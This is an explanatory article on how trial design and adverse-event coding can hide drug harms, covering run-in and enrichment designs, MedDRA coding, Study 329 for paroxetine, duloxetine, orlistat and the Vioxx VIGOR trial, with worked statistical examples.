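Suppose 10% of the people eligible for a trial are susceptible to a side effect. On the drug, 30% of them will have it, compared with 1% of everyone else. Without a run-in, the rate on the drug is 10% × 30% + 90% × 1%, or 3.9%.

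If a run-in removes four fifths of the susceptible people, 80 of every 1,000 entrants leave and 920 remain, 20 of them susceptible. If all 920 took the drug, those 20 would have 6 events and the other 900 would have 9, for a total of 15 events in 920 people, or about 1.6%.

If the risk on placebo is 1% for everyone, the run-in reduces the relative risk from 3.9 to 1.6. In a trial with 1,000 people per group, power falls from 99% to about 24%.

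This calculation assumes an active run-in, in which people take the drug. Many run-ins use only a placebo, to screen out people who forget their tablets or who get better without treatment. A placebo run-in can't identify people who react badly to the drug. It may raise the recorded rate of harm, because the people who remain take their tablets more reliably.

### The Heart Protection Study

The Heart Protection Study tested simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin, in British patients at high risk of heart attacks and strokes. Before randomisation, patients took placebo for four weeks and then simvastatin for four to six weeks. More than a third of the 32,145 people who entered this run-in left, and the researchers randomised the remaining 20,536. *Effects of simvastatin 40 mg daily on muscle and liver adverse effects* (Armitage, Bowman and colleagues, 2009) lists why people left. The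 table combines the reasons recorded before the randomisation appointment with those recorded at it.

| Recorded reason for leaving | People |
|---|---|
| Own wishes, or doubts about long-term adherence | 4,694 |
| Missed the appointment and gave no reason | 3,129 |
| A doctor advised against taking part | 1,400 |
| Screening blood test results | 1,132 |
| Adverse events other than muscle problems | 571 |
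| New unexplained muscle symptoms | 531 |
| Started another cholesterol-lowering drug | 271 |
| Heart attack, stroke, angina, cancer or death | 202 |
| Myopathy (muscle damage confirmed by a blood test) | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 476 |

Some people had more than one reason, so the numbers add up to more than the 11,609 who left. Fewer than one in ten of them left because of muscle problems or other adverse events. Most of the blood test exclusions were also unrelated to simvastatin, since staff took the samples before anyone received it.

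The initial placebo phase gives a rough check on whether simvastatin made people withdraw. Before the appointment, 193 people withdrew because of "other" adverse events during the placebo phase and 217 during the simvastatin phase, which was as long or longer. This is good evidence that the drug caused few of those withdrawals. But the comparison leaves out people who mentioned a problem only at the appointment, and the 3,129 who never came, some of whom may have felt unwell without saying so.

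Armitage and colleagues also argue that removing the 531 people with muscle symptoms made little difference, because after randomisation such symptoms were equally common on simvastatin and placebo. That argument is partly circular, since the later comparison included only people who had passed the run-in. The small size of the group is more reassuring. The 531 were only 2.2% of those who attended the appointment, so even if simvastatin had caused every case, the run-in could not have hidden widespread muscle pain among attendees.

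### Early harm from carvedilol

Run-ins in trials of carvedilol, a heart failure drug, removed more of the harm from the observed results. Carvedilol can worsen heart failure in the first weeks, before any benefit appears. *Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials* (Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea, 1998) recalculated the results of two trials with the run-in events included.

In the Australian and New Zealand trial, 14.5% of patients randomised to carvedilol withdrew because of adverse effects, compared with 6.3% on placebo. Another 27 patients had left during the run-in because they could not tolerate the drug. Adding them to the carvedilol group raises its rate to 24.4%, nearly four times the placebo rate. That figure is too high, because without a run-in about half of those 27 would have been assigned to placebo. Adding only half of them gives about 20%, still roughly three times the placebo rate.

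In the larger US trial, 1,197 eligible patients entered the run-in, and 67 left it because of adverse events, including seven who died. Among the remaining patients, 5.7% of those on carvedilol stopped treatment because of adverse reactions, compared with 7.8% of those on placebo, so carvedilol looked easier to tolerate than placebo. When Pablos-Méndez and colleagues added the 60 non-fatal events from the run-in to carvedilol's total, its rate became 1.83 times the placebo rate.

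They present this as the scenario least favourable to the drug. Everyone in the run-in took carvedilol, so there was no comparison group to show how many of these very ill patients would have got worse anyway. Carvedilol still reduced deaths even when all seven deaths in the run-in were counted against it. A doctor could still reasonably prescribe it, but would need to watch patients closely in the first weeks.

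### Trials with and without a run-in

*Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* (Murphy, O'Donnell et al., 2022) compared 66 trials with a run-in to 111 without one, to find out whether run-ins usually change results. All the trials tested drugs to prevent heart disease and strokes, with 668,901 participants in total. The study matched trials of the same class of drug that had similar patients, control groups and outcomes.

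For adverse events that made people stop treatment, 26 of the run-in trials could be matched with trials that had no run-in. People on the drug were 1.22 times as likely as controls to stop for this reason in trials with a run-in, and 1.19 times as likely in trials without one. In the matched comparison, the ratio of these relative risks was 1.05 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.29). A ratio below 1 would mean that trials with a run-in found less harm. A separate analysis, adjusted for differences such as age and trial size, gave a ratio of 0.86 (0.68 to 1.07).

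Murphy and colleagues conclude that run-ins are unlikely to bias relative estimates of adverse effects. Their intervals make it very unlikely that the average distortion for these drugs is as large as the one in the invented example, where the ratio would be about 0.4, but they do not exclude a smaller distortion. Of the 66 run-ins, 42 used only placebo, so they could not have removed people who reacted badly to the drug. Only 23 included a phase on the active drug. The average across all the trials is therefore weak evidence about a drug like carvedilol.

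The review also could not assess adverse events as a whole, because the trials reported them too inconsistently. It covers only harms that made people stop taking the drug, so it leaves out any side effect that a patient puts up with for years.

*Run‐in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia* (Hulshof, Zuidema and colleagues, 2019) concludes from 35 trials, 29 of which had a run-in, that run-ins reduced the estimated risks. The odds of drowsiness were 2.8 times as high on the drug as on placebo in trials with a run-in, and 3.5 times as high in the others. For death, the ratios were 1.4 and 1.6. But the interval for drowsiness without a run-in is 1.2 to 10.7, so chance could easily explain the gap. Only two trials gave patients the drug being tested during the run-in. The other trials with a run-in mostly gave placebo or just took patients off their previous medicines,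 so it is hard to see how they would have screened out people who could not tolerate the drug being tested.

### Enrichment designs

Some trials go further and randomise only people who have already done well on the drug. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes the usual version for chronic pain. Everyone takes the drug openly for several weeks. Patients who have tolerated it and whose pain has eased, for example by at least 30%, then either continue with it or switch to placebo, without knowing which. If the drug works, pain should return in the placebo group. This design may detect a benefit better because people who gain nothing from the drug no longer dilute the result.

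In their opioid review, Busse and colleagues separated the trials that had removed people with troublesome adverse events or a poor response from those that had not. This gives an unusually clear measure of how much removing such people can affect harm rates.

| Trials | Vomiting on placebo | Vomiting on opioids | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 with enrichment | 2.3% | 5.9% | 2.50 |
| 33 without enrichment | 2.3% | 9.4% | 4.12 |

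The difference between the two relative risks was statistically significant (p = 0.007). The placebo rates were identical, which makes it less likely that the enriched trials enrolled patients less prone to vomiting or recorded it less carefully. But the designs were not assigned at random, and the trials may have differed in other ways. Some patients may also have got over their early nausea before the randomised phase began, in which case the comparison left out vomiting that the drug had caused.

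Switching people to placebo creates another problem if the drug causes dependence. Patients who suddenly stop an opioid can have withdrawal symptoms, including pain. If staff record these as adverse events on placebo, the drug looks safer by comparison. Withdrawal can also exaggerate the drug's benefit, because patients on placebo may feel worse than if they had never taken the drug. *Does opioid therapy enhance quality of life in patients* adds that patients who already know how the drug feels may guess when they have been switched.

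### Duration, dose and comparator

If a harm occurs at a steady rate, a shorter trial records fewer cases but leaves the relative risk unchanged. If the harm takes months to develop, a short trial may find no difference between the drug and control groups.

Hydroxyethyl starch is a fluid that doctors used to restore blood volume in very ill patients. Wiedermann (2008), in *Systematic review of randomized clinical trials on the use of hydroxyethyl starch*, found 12 trials in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Ten of them observed patients for five days or less, mostly to measure how well the heart, lungs and circulation were working. Two large trials published in 2012 followed patients for 90 days. According to Wiedermann (2014), in *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch*, patients given starch in both trials needed treatment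 to replace their kidney function more often than those given salt solutions. In one of them, starch also increased deaths. These trials were also much larger than most of the earlier ones, which made harm easier to detect. In 2013 the European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended suspending the products.

Short trials are common even for drugs that people take for years. In *Associations between statins and adverse events in primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, Cai, Abel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 trials of statins in people without heart disease and found that 27 lasted six months or less. They warn that such trials may have missed severe long-term harms. None of the 96 opioid trials followed patients for longer than six months.

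Testing a drug at a low dose can hide a harm if the risk rises with dose and doctors later prescribe more. Only 21 of the 96 opioid trials used average daily doses equivalent to 90 mg of morphine or more, although doctors commonly prescribe at least 200 mg. This matters less if the harm depends little on dose, but there is little direct evidence on whether it does. The six opioid trials that compared doses found no clear increase in stomach and bowel problems at higher doses. Among the statins, Cai and colleagues found a significant relationship with dose only for atorvastatin and abnormal liver tests, and even that estimate was very imprecise. For most drugs, then, trials at one dose leave the risk at a higher dose uncertain. Armitage and colleagues say it is unclear whether their reassuring liver results for simvastatin at 40 mg also apply at 80 mg.

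Dosing can also exaggerate harm. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* argues that many trials raised the dose too quickly, which makes side effects worse than they would be with careful treatment.

A trial measures a drug's harms only relative to a comparator, so the choice of comparator affects how harmful the drug appears. In the antipsychotic trials with a run-in that Hulshof and colleagues reviewed, older drugs tripled the odds of movement problems such as stiffness and tremor compared with placebo, while newer ones multiplied them by 1.6. These figures suggest that a direct comparison would show the newer drugs roughly halving the odds. A company could truthfully advertise that result even though its drug causes movement problems. The direct comparison is still useful to a doctor who has to choose between the two drugs, but the placebo comparison is the relevant one for a patient who might take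 neither.

A comparator that protects patients makes a harmless drug look dangerous. This was Merck's explanation for why patients had more heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen.

### Which patients the harm rate describes

Pablos-Méndez and colleagues stress that randomising patients after the selection keeps the groups comparable. The trial's comparison is therefore still valid, but it applies to people who had tolerated the drug before randomisation.

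Sometimes doctors need to know how a drug affects the patients who respond to it. In the 1980s, many heart specialists gave patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and continued the treatment if the extra beats subsided. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial copied this practice. It used a run-in to look for a drug and dose that suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomised only those whose extra beats had subsided. The researchers stopped the trial early because more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. The run-in made this finding harder to dismiss, because the drugs had already suppressed these patients' extra beats.

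Armitage and colleagues make a similar case for the Heart Protection Study, arguing that people who cannot tolerate a statin will stop taking it, so their long-term risk of muscle damage is "moot". This is a good argument for harms that build up over years of treatment, but it is much weaker for harms that occur in the first weeks, as the deaths in the carvedilol run-in show. A doctor who writes a first prescription does not yet know whether the patient would have passed the run-in. In the invented example, a doctor who relies on the trial's rate of 1.6% would expect 16 of 1,000 new patients to have the side effect, but should expect 39.

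Researchers can avoid most of this problem by reporting what happened before randomisation. A trial of tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, randomised only the 215 of its 632 patients who had improved on the drug, but it reported adverse effects from every phase. Readers could see that 18% of all participants had withdrawn because of them. By contrast, of the 66 run-in trials that Murphy and colleagues examined, 38 gave the number of people excluded during the run-in, and only 20 clearly stated how many had left because of adverse events.

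## How coding and classification change harm counts

A harm can be missing from a trial's tables even if staff recorded every event and nobody deleted a record. The tables depend on which dictionary term the sponsor's coder chooses for each event, how analysts group the terms, and which groups they report.

### From the investigator's words to a term

The MedDRA dictionary has five levels. The lowest contains many thousands of entries, including synonyms and alternative spellings, and the coder matches the investigator's phrase to one of them. Each entry belongs to a preferred term, the level at which analysts usually count events. Each preferred term has one main class, such as infections or psychiatric disorders, so that the standard tables count an event only once. For example, "common cold" comes under the preferred term "nasopharyngitis", which comes under infections.

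Companies cannot add terms to MedDRA, but their coders still choose which of its terms to use. According to Schroll and colleagues, a coder could put insomnia under any of 11 preferred terms. In the study where two coders chose different preferred terms for 12% of events, they disagreed on only about 5% at a higher level of the dictionary, so many of the mismatched terms were closely related. But a medical committee judged 8% of the codes to be inaccurate even among those the coders had found easy.

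The choice of dictionary also affects which harms appear most common. When one team coded the same trial twice, it used 169 terms from an older dictionary and 267 from MedDRA, and the list of the ten most common adverse events changed substantially. MedDRA had an exact or acceptable match for 90% of the doctors' descriptions, compared with 62% for the older dictionary. The drawback of more terms is that each one covers fewer events.

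### One harm under several terms

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group, and 16 people on the drug and 4 on placebo become agitated. If the drug had no effect, each of the 20 cases would be equally likely to fall in either group. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would then occur about once in 85 trials, so p is about 0.01.

Now suppose the coders spread the same cases evenly over "agitation", "anxiety", "nervousness" and "restlessness". Each term has four cases on the drug and one on placebo. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance three times in eight, so p is about 0.38 for every term. An article that lists only events affecting at least 5% of patients would leave out all four terms, since each was recorded in 4% of patients on the drug.

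*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) warns that a problem affecting more than 10% of patients could disappear from an article if its cases are split across several coding terms. A reader who can see all the terms can add up the cases, and the MedDRA dictionary comes with standard searches for related terms. But the analyst has to decide to run those searches, and Schroll and colleagues found that researchers rarely use such methods.

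Official coding rules can also split one kind of harm across several codes. Under the MedDRA manual that Schroll and colleagues examined, coders record an intentional overdose as an overdose, not as a suicide attempt. They record "cut her own wrist" as "self inflicted laceration" unless the investigator wrote that the purpose was suicide. The rule has a sensible basis, because a coder who has never met the patient should not guess at motives, but a count of events coded as "suicide attempt" will miss some suicide attempts.

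### Symptoms that counted only if they were bothersome

Orlistat causes weight loss by reducing fat absorption from the gut, so bowel symptoms are an expected side effect. Roche, which sponsored the seven trials examined in *Assessment of Adverse Events in Protocols, Clinical Study Reports, and Published Papers*, coded adverse events using a glossary that the company could update.

Under three of the protocols, investigators had to avoid the word "diarrhoea", on the grounds that it had no well-accepted definition, and choose from terms such as "liquid stools" and "faecal urgency". Investigators in six of the trials wrote "diarrhoea" anyway, and the sponsor changed it to "liquid stools" every time. Under the coding rules in the clinical study reports, liquid stools, soft stools, fatty stools and more frequent bowel movements counted as adverse events only if the patient described them as bothersome.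 Symptoms outside the gut did not have to meet this requirement, and two of the protocols did not mention it.

The rule applied to both groups, and neither patients nor their doctors knew who was taking orlistat, so the rule did not necessarily reverse any comparison between them. It would have hidden mainly mild symptoms. But those symptoms were more common among patients taking the drug, and a reader of the tables would have underestimated how many people had them.

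Counting patients instead of episodes had a larger effect. In the newest trial, the researchers searched an appendix by hand and found 1,318 adverse events that were missing from the main text of the study report. Most patients had repeated episodes of the same event, which the sponsor had counted once. Neither the study report nor the article stated that people on orlistat had adverse events on an average of 22.7 days, compared with 14.9 days on placebo, or that their events were more severe.

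That trial also shows how a treatment's failure to work can be counted as a harm. All the patients had diabetes, and some were withdrawn because of high blood sugar. The sponsor classed these withdrawals as due to adverse events, which gave the placebo group more adverse-event withdrawals than the orlistat group. The trials date from the mid-1990s and concern one drug, so they show what a sponsor could do under the rules of the time, but not how common it was.

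### Study 329

The best-known dispute about coding concerns Study 329, a trial of paroxetine, an SSRI antidepressant sold as Paxil and Seroxat. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for the trial. Between 1994 and 1997, 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression. They randomised 93 to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to placebo for eight weeks. Investigators looked for adverse events by asking patients an open question about whether they felt different in any way.

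Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and 21 co-authors published the results in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated. In the company's coding dictionary, ADECS, most of the suicidal events appeared as "emotional lability", which would suggest mood swings or tearfulness to most doctors.

In 2013 researchers asked GSK to correct the published account. The company did not offer to, so Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial. They took the investigators' original words from an appendix to the clinical study report and coded them again with MedDRA before adding the names of the drugs. The table gives the number of patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour in each account. Le Noury and colleagues did not test harms for significance, so the p values here come from Fisher's exact test on their counts for paroxetine and placebo.

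| Account | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 of 93 | 3 of 95 | 1 of 87 | 0.21 |
| Clinical study report | 7 of 93 | 3 of 95 | 1 of 87 | 0.07 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 of 93 | 4 of 95 | 2 of 87 | 0.02 |

Coding explains only part of the increase. The reanalysis also included events from the taper, the one to two weeks in which patients gradually came off the drug. The sponsor had assigned those events to a later phase of the trial. Le Noury and colleagues name three cases that other coders might classify differently. If all three patients had been on paroxetine and none of their cases counted, the split would be 8 to 2 and p would be about 0.10.

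The 2001 article also grouped psychiatric events with dizziness and headache under "nervous system", a category with 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Without dizziness and headache, which were common in every group, 61 events remain on paroxetine and 15 on placebo. The broad category obscured the difference, as splitting does in the agitation example.

The article reported serious adverse events in 11 patients on paroxetine and two on placebo, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p is about 0.02). But it added that the treating investigators had considered only one of the 11 cases related to paroxetine. Some of the investigators' judgements were odd. One investigator, who knew that a suicidal patient was taking placebo, called the event "definitely related to treatment" because the treatment had not worked.

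Le Noury and colleagues asked GSK for the case report forms to check the study report itself, and the company made about 77,000 pages available through a remote desktop. The researchers could see only one page at a time and could not print. They spent about a thousand hours examining the forms of 93 patients, a third of the total. These were the 85 patients the study report listed as withdrawn and eight others known to have become suicidal.

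The reanalysis found events that nobody had copied into the study report. The report was missing 23 of 159 events on paroxetine (14%) and 10 of 77 on placebo (13%). The similar percentages suggest careless copying more than selective omission, although about half of the missing events on paroxetine were psychiatric. The researchers also changed some of the recorded reasons for leaving the trial. The study report listed no one as leaving because of suicidality during the eight weeks or the taper. The reanalysis listed five patients on paroxetine, two on imipramine and one on placebo.

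### The replies

GSK told the researchers that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and denied that it was false, fraudulent or misleading. Nine of the original authors replied in a letter. David Healy, a co-author of the reanalysis, published the letter with his own response (Healy (2015), in *Study 329*).

The nine authors pointed out that MedDRA was not available when they did the study. They said it was unsurprising that better tools allowed a better analysis of the events 15 years later, and that this was not a valid criticism of the original work. This is a fair defence of using the older dictionary, but it does not explain why the article reported two fewer suicidal patients on paroxetine than the study report, which used the same dictionary. Healy also asked why the article put headaches with emotional lability under "nervous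 system", when the study report had listed them under "body as a whole". He asked whether anyone still had a copy of ADECS, which would show whether coders had any other term for a suicidal event.

The original investigators also objected that the reanalysis applied a strict statistical standard to benefits but none to harms, for which it could at least have given confidence intervals. Le Noury and colleagues had already answered that nobody designs trials with enough power to test for harms, and that they preferred to report all the counts. The objection is still a good one, because intervals would have shown how uncertain the counts were. For suicidal events, however, a conventional test of the reanalysed counts supports Le Noury and colleagues.

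The letter also denied the reanalysis's claim that the article was ghostwritten, and defended the depression measures that the authors had added after writing the protocol. The reanalysis found no significant benefit from either drug on the measures named in the protocol.

In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges that included promoting paroxetine for adolescents, for whom it was never approved. The allegations included helping to prepare and publish a misleading article, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal attached an expression of concern to the article in September 2025 and said a review was under way. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported in April that a court had dismissed a lawsuit seeking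 the article's retraction.

### Other antidepressant trials

Researchers have found similar problems in other companies' reports. *Coding of adverse events of suicidality in clinical study reports of duloxetine* (Maund, Tendal and colleagues, 2014) compared tables of coded events with narratives, short accounts of what happened to individual patients, from nine trials of duloxetine for depression. The two sources suggested different numbers of suicidal events, and the researchers considered the narratives more informative, according to *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* (Ferran and Nevitt, 2019).

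The same group also studied four trials of duloxetine for urinary incontinence. One patient's "nervous breakdown" had been coded as "mental disorder", and another's "feeling drugged" as "somnolence" (sleepiness). Eight events in five patients, all on duloxetine, appeared only in the text of the patients' narratives. The group still concluded, as an earlier review of the published articles had, that the drug's benefits for incontinence did not outweigh its harms.

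*Suicidality and aggression during antidepressant treatment* (Sharma, Guski and colleagues, 2016) examined five antidepressants in 70 trials with 18,526 patients. In the appendices listing individual patients, which the researchers had for only 32 of the trials, they found suicide attempts that the reports themselves described as "emotional lability" or "worsening depression". Sharma told Scientific American (*The Hidden Harm of Antidepressants*) that many appendices were available to regulators only on request, and that the regulators had never requested them. The Hospitalist (*Serious harm may be underreported in clinical trials*) reported that children and adolescents on the drugs had about twice the risk of suicidality and aggression, but that the researchers found no such association in adults.

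Counts can also shift in trials without a company sponsor. The US National Institute of Mental Health paid for a trial of 439 depressed adolescents, some of whom took the SSRI fluoxetine. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, compared two publications from the trial. The first covered the 12-week randomised phase, in which 10 of 109 patients on fluoxetine and three of 112 on placebo had suicidal events, a significant difference. The second covered 36 weeks, and its counts for the two groups were 16 and 12, which was not a significant difference.

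Nine of the 12 patients in the second placebo count were taking an antidepressant when the event happened. Counting them under placebo follows the intention-to-treat principle, but here it made the groups harder to compare because many patients in the placebo group had started an antidepressant. A note under a table gave the figures for events during the assigned treatment, which were still significantly higher on fluoxetine.

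### Why recoding should be blind

Someone who rereads a trial's records can be biased too. Researchers usually choose a trial because they already distrust it, and Ferran and Nevitt caution that the published re-readings, most of which changed the conclusions, are a selective sample. Companies have disputed some of the methods. Healy, a co-author of the Study 329 reanalysis, had been an expert witness against GSK, and a law firm had paid another co-author to analyse documents for a class action over the trial. The reanalysis also has an error in its table, which gives the study report's total for adverse events on paroxetine as 338, although the rows add up to 459.

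Ambiguous records leave the most room for bias. Suppose each group in a trial has five clear suicidal events and ten doubtful ones, such as "took extra tablets". A coder who suspects the drug and can see who took it might count six of the doubtful events in the drug group and two in the placebo group, for totals of 11 on the drug and 7 on placebo. A sponsor's coder with the opposite expectation could reverse those totals. If neither coder knew who took the drug, and each accepted four in ten doubtful events, both would count nine events in each group on average.

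In a blinded recoding, reviewers classify the records of every group without knowing who received which treatment, using definitions fixed in advance. Le Noury and colleagues coded blind, but they chose which case report forms to open and did not measure how often their two reviewers agreed.

By 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration had noticed that companies coded suicidal events inconsistently. It commissioned a panel of suicide experts from Columbia University to reclassify the events from 23 antidepressant trials in children and adolescents, using a standard scheme and without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Spielmans and colleagues report that the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77). Nobody in the trials had died by suicide. In October 2004 the agency required a warning on the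 drugs' labels.

GSK carried out a similar blinded review of its own paroxetine trials in young people. It found suicide-related events in 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% on placebo, a significant difference. GSK's coding had obscured this harm in Study 329, but the company found it when its reviewers did not know which patients had taken the drug.

In those trials, answers to the suicide questions on the depression rating scales did not differ between the groups. Spielmans and colleagues take this as evidence that the scales are poor at detecting suicidal events. It is also possible that patients with more side effects talked to staff more often and so had more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. Blinded recoding cannot correct for this difference in reporting.

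Recoding also requires access to the investigators' own words. Zarin and Tse (2016), in *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting*, argue that trial registration and public results might have exposed many of the problems with Study 329, but not the miscoding. Most of the prominent proposals for sharing patients' data would release only coded datasets, which would not reveal that an event coded as "emotional lability" was a suicide attempt. The European Medicines Agency publishes study reports, but when researchers checked them in November 2017, companies had completely blacked out the patient narratives in most of them, probably to protect patients' privacy.

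## What court documents showed about Vioxx

Outside researchers rarely see a drug company's internal memos and unpublished analyses, even when a regulator releases the full clinical study report. Merck's files on the painkiller Vioxx are an exception because thousands of patients sued the company after it withdrew the drug in September 2004, and some of the internal documents their lawyers obtained became public during the lawsuits. Readers can now compare what Merck's staff had calculated about heart attacks and deaths with what the company told journals and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

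### A painkiller meant to spare the stomach

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block both forms of the enzyme cyclooxygenase, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can cause bleeding ulcers. Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, blocks COX-2 and largely spares COX-1. The FDA approved it in May 1999. More than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

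Rofecoxib's selectivity for COX-2 gave scientists a reason to worry about the heart. The body makes prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and discourages clots, and thromboxane, which does the opposite. Before Merck finished its main arthritis trials, studies suggested that COX-2 drugs cut prostacyclin production by half or more. Rofecoxib had no effect on thromboxane, so in theory it could make clots more likely. According to Merck's own history of the drug, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), the company included these data in its 1998 application to the FDA.

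Merck then looked for clots in its arthritis trials of about 5,400 patients. Serious events that might involve a clot, such as heart attacks and strokes, were about as common on rofecoxib as on older painkillers (relative risk 0.92, confidence interval 0.50 to 1.67). The comparison with placebo rested on 14 events on rofecoxib and 4 on placebo. Its confidence interval was 0.34 to 3.23, so the drug could still have tripled the risk. *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*, in The Pink Sheet, reported that the FDA's medical reviewers considered the events too few for meaningful conclusions.

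In 1998 Merck also set up panels of outside specialists to judge every suspected clotting event in its later trials. The specialists did not know which drug each patient had taken. Few of the trials described in earlier sections had such careful checks for a harm.

### The VIGOR trial

The FDA wanted long-term evidence that rofecoxib was safer for the gut, and Merck wanted to remove the ulcer warning from the label. The Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research trial (VIGOR) assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen for a median of nine months. Those on rofecoxib took 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. Patients could not take aspirin, because it can also cause ulcers and would have made the two drugs harder to compare.

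Rofecoxib protected the gut. The specialists confirmed an ulcer, perforation or bleed in 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen. But they also confirmed clotting events in 45 patients on rofecoxib and 19 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.38 (1.39 to 4.00). The FDA's statistician, Li, in *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, listed serious adverse events of every kind in 378 patients on rofecoxib and 315 on naproxen, a significant difference. By that measure, patients on rofecoxib were worse off overall, even though they had fewer ulcers.

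Merck announced the imbalance in a press release in March 2000, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial that November. Berman points out in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that the article reversed its comparison of the drugs when it turned to heart attacks. It gave the risk of gut problems on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but reported that heart attacks were less common on naproxen (0.1% against 0.4%), with a relative risk of 0.2. This is equivalent to a four- or fivefold risk on rofecoxib, but it reads as good news about naproxen. The article did not give the number of heart attacks.

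### Three heart attacks and two cut-off dates

Five years later, the journal's editors formally warned in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. A Merck memo dated 5 July 2000, which emerged in a lawsuit, showed that at least two of the article's authors knew about the heart attacks at least two weeks before they submitted the first revision, and four and a half months before publication.

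The table gives the editors' counts, rofecoxib first. "Aspirin indicated" means that the patient's medical history called for low-dose aspirin to protect the heart.

| Patients | Heart attacks as published | Relative risk | With the three added | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 and 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 20 and 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Aspirin indicated | 8 and 0 | Infinite (lower limit 1.65) | 8 and 0 | Infinite (lower limit 1.66) |
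| Aspirin not indicated | 9 and 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) | 12 and 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

The three heart events were missing because the trial's cut-off date for heart events came before the one for gut events. Thomas Schnitzer, a co-author of the article from outside Merck, explained why in an interview, Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). The trial's independent safety board had decided during the study that heart events needed a separate analysis, and it set their cut-off date without telling the investigators. Schnitzer remembered the gap between the two dates as about two weeks. The editors' figures suggest it was closer to five, because the later count adds 383 person-years on rofecoxib, and 4,047 patients can contribute at most 155 person-years in two weeks.

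The trial stopped counting heart attacks weeks before it stopped counting ulcers, which favoured rofecoxib because late ulcers on naproxen still made it look better by comparison. Setting cut-off dates in advance is good practice, since it stops a company from choosing them after seeing the results, but a cut-off for the main analysis doesn't prevent authors from mentioning later events.

The omission made little difference. At the rate of the preceding months, patients on rofecoxib would have had about 2.8 heart attacks in the extra time, and they had three. Schnitzer argued that four times the risk and five times the risk are essentially the same, which is correct when the confidence intervals are this wide. That similarity is also a reason to think the published figure was already alarming.

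The editors also determined from a computer diskette that someone had deleted data on heart events from the manuscript two days before its first submission in May 2000. Schnitzer replied that the deleted table was empty. The editors' notice did not reproduce the deleted material, so readers cannot tell from it which account is right.

Both sides had interests at stake. Schnitzer was leading trials for NicOx, a company that had just made a deal with Merck. The editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA made them public, and had assumed the authors learned of them too late to include them. According to Berman, one of the editors later acknowledged that lax editing might have helped the authors make misleading claims, and the journal had sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck.

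### How a subgroup became a reassurance

According to the article, the risk of a heart attack differed between patients who should have been taking aspirin and the rest. Only 321 patients, about 4% of the trial, should have been taking it, and all eight of their heart attacks happened on rofecoxib. In the other 96%, the difference between the drugs was not significant. A doctor could conclude that rofecoxib raised the risk only for the few patients who should have been on aspirin anyway.

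The counts don't support this. Nine heart attacks against four is a null result only because the confidence interval for the risk ratio includes 1, meaning no effect, and the same interval includes a tenfold increase. A split of 9 to 4 is 2.6 times as likely if rofecoxib doubles the risk as if it has no effect. Adding the three missing heart attacks makes the split 12 to 4, which is about six times as likely if the drug doubles the risk as if it has no effect.

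The misleading conclusion, which Curfman and colleagues blamed on the omission, did not follow even from the published numbers. A significant result in one subgroup and a non-significant one in another do not show that the subgroups differ. That requires comparing 8 and 0 directly with 9 and 4. Fisher's exact test gives a p value of about 0.13 for that comparison, and about 0.26 with the three heart attacks added.

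Merck also had a larger count of events, which suggested the opposite. Li's review includes the company's analysis of all confirmed clotting events, such as strokes and blocked veins. Among patients with no need for aspirin, these events were 1.89 times as common on rofecoxib (confidence interval 1.03 to 3.45), a statistically significant difference. Merck submitted its statistical report to the FDA in June 2000, five months before the article appeared.

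### The naproxen explanation

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen was preventing heart attacks, and the article presented this as a theory.

The idea that naproxen protected the heart was reasonable. Aspirin does so by stopping platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, from clumping together. In a study by Merck and outside researchers, naproxen at the VIGOR dose suppressed clumping almost completely from one dose to the next, much as aspirin does. Ibuprofen did so only at its peak effect, and diclofenac reduced clumping by less than 40%. In a trial of patients who had just been treated for a heart attack, those given flurbiprofen, a related drug that also acts strongly on platelets, had 71% fewer further attacks than those given a placebo.

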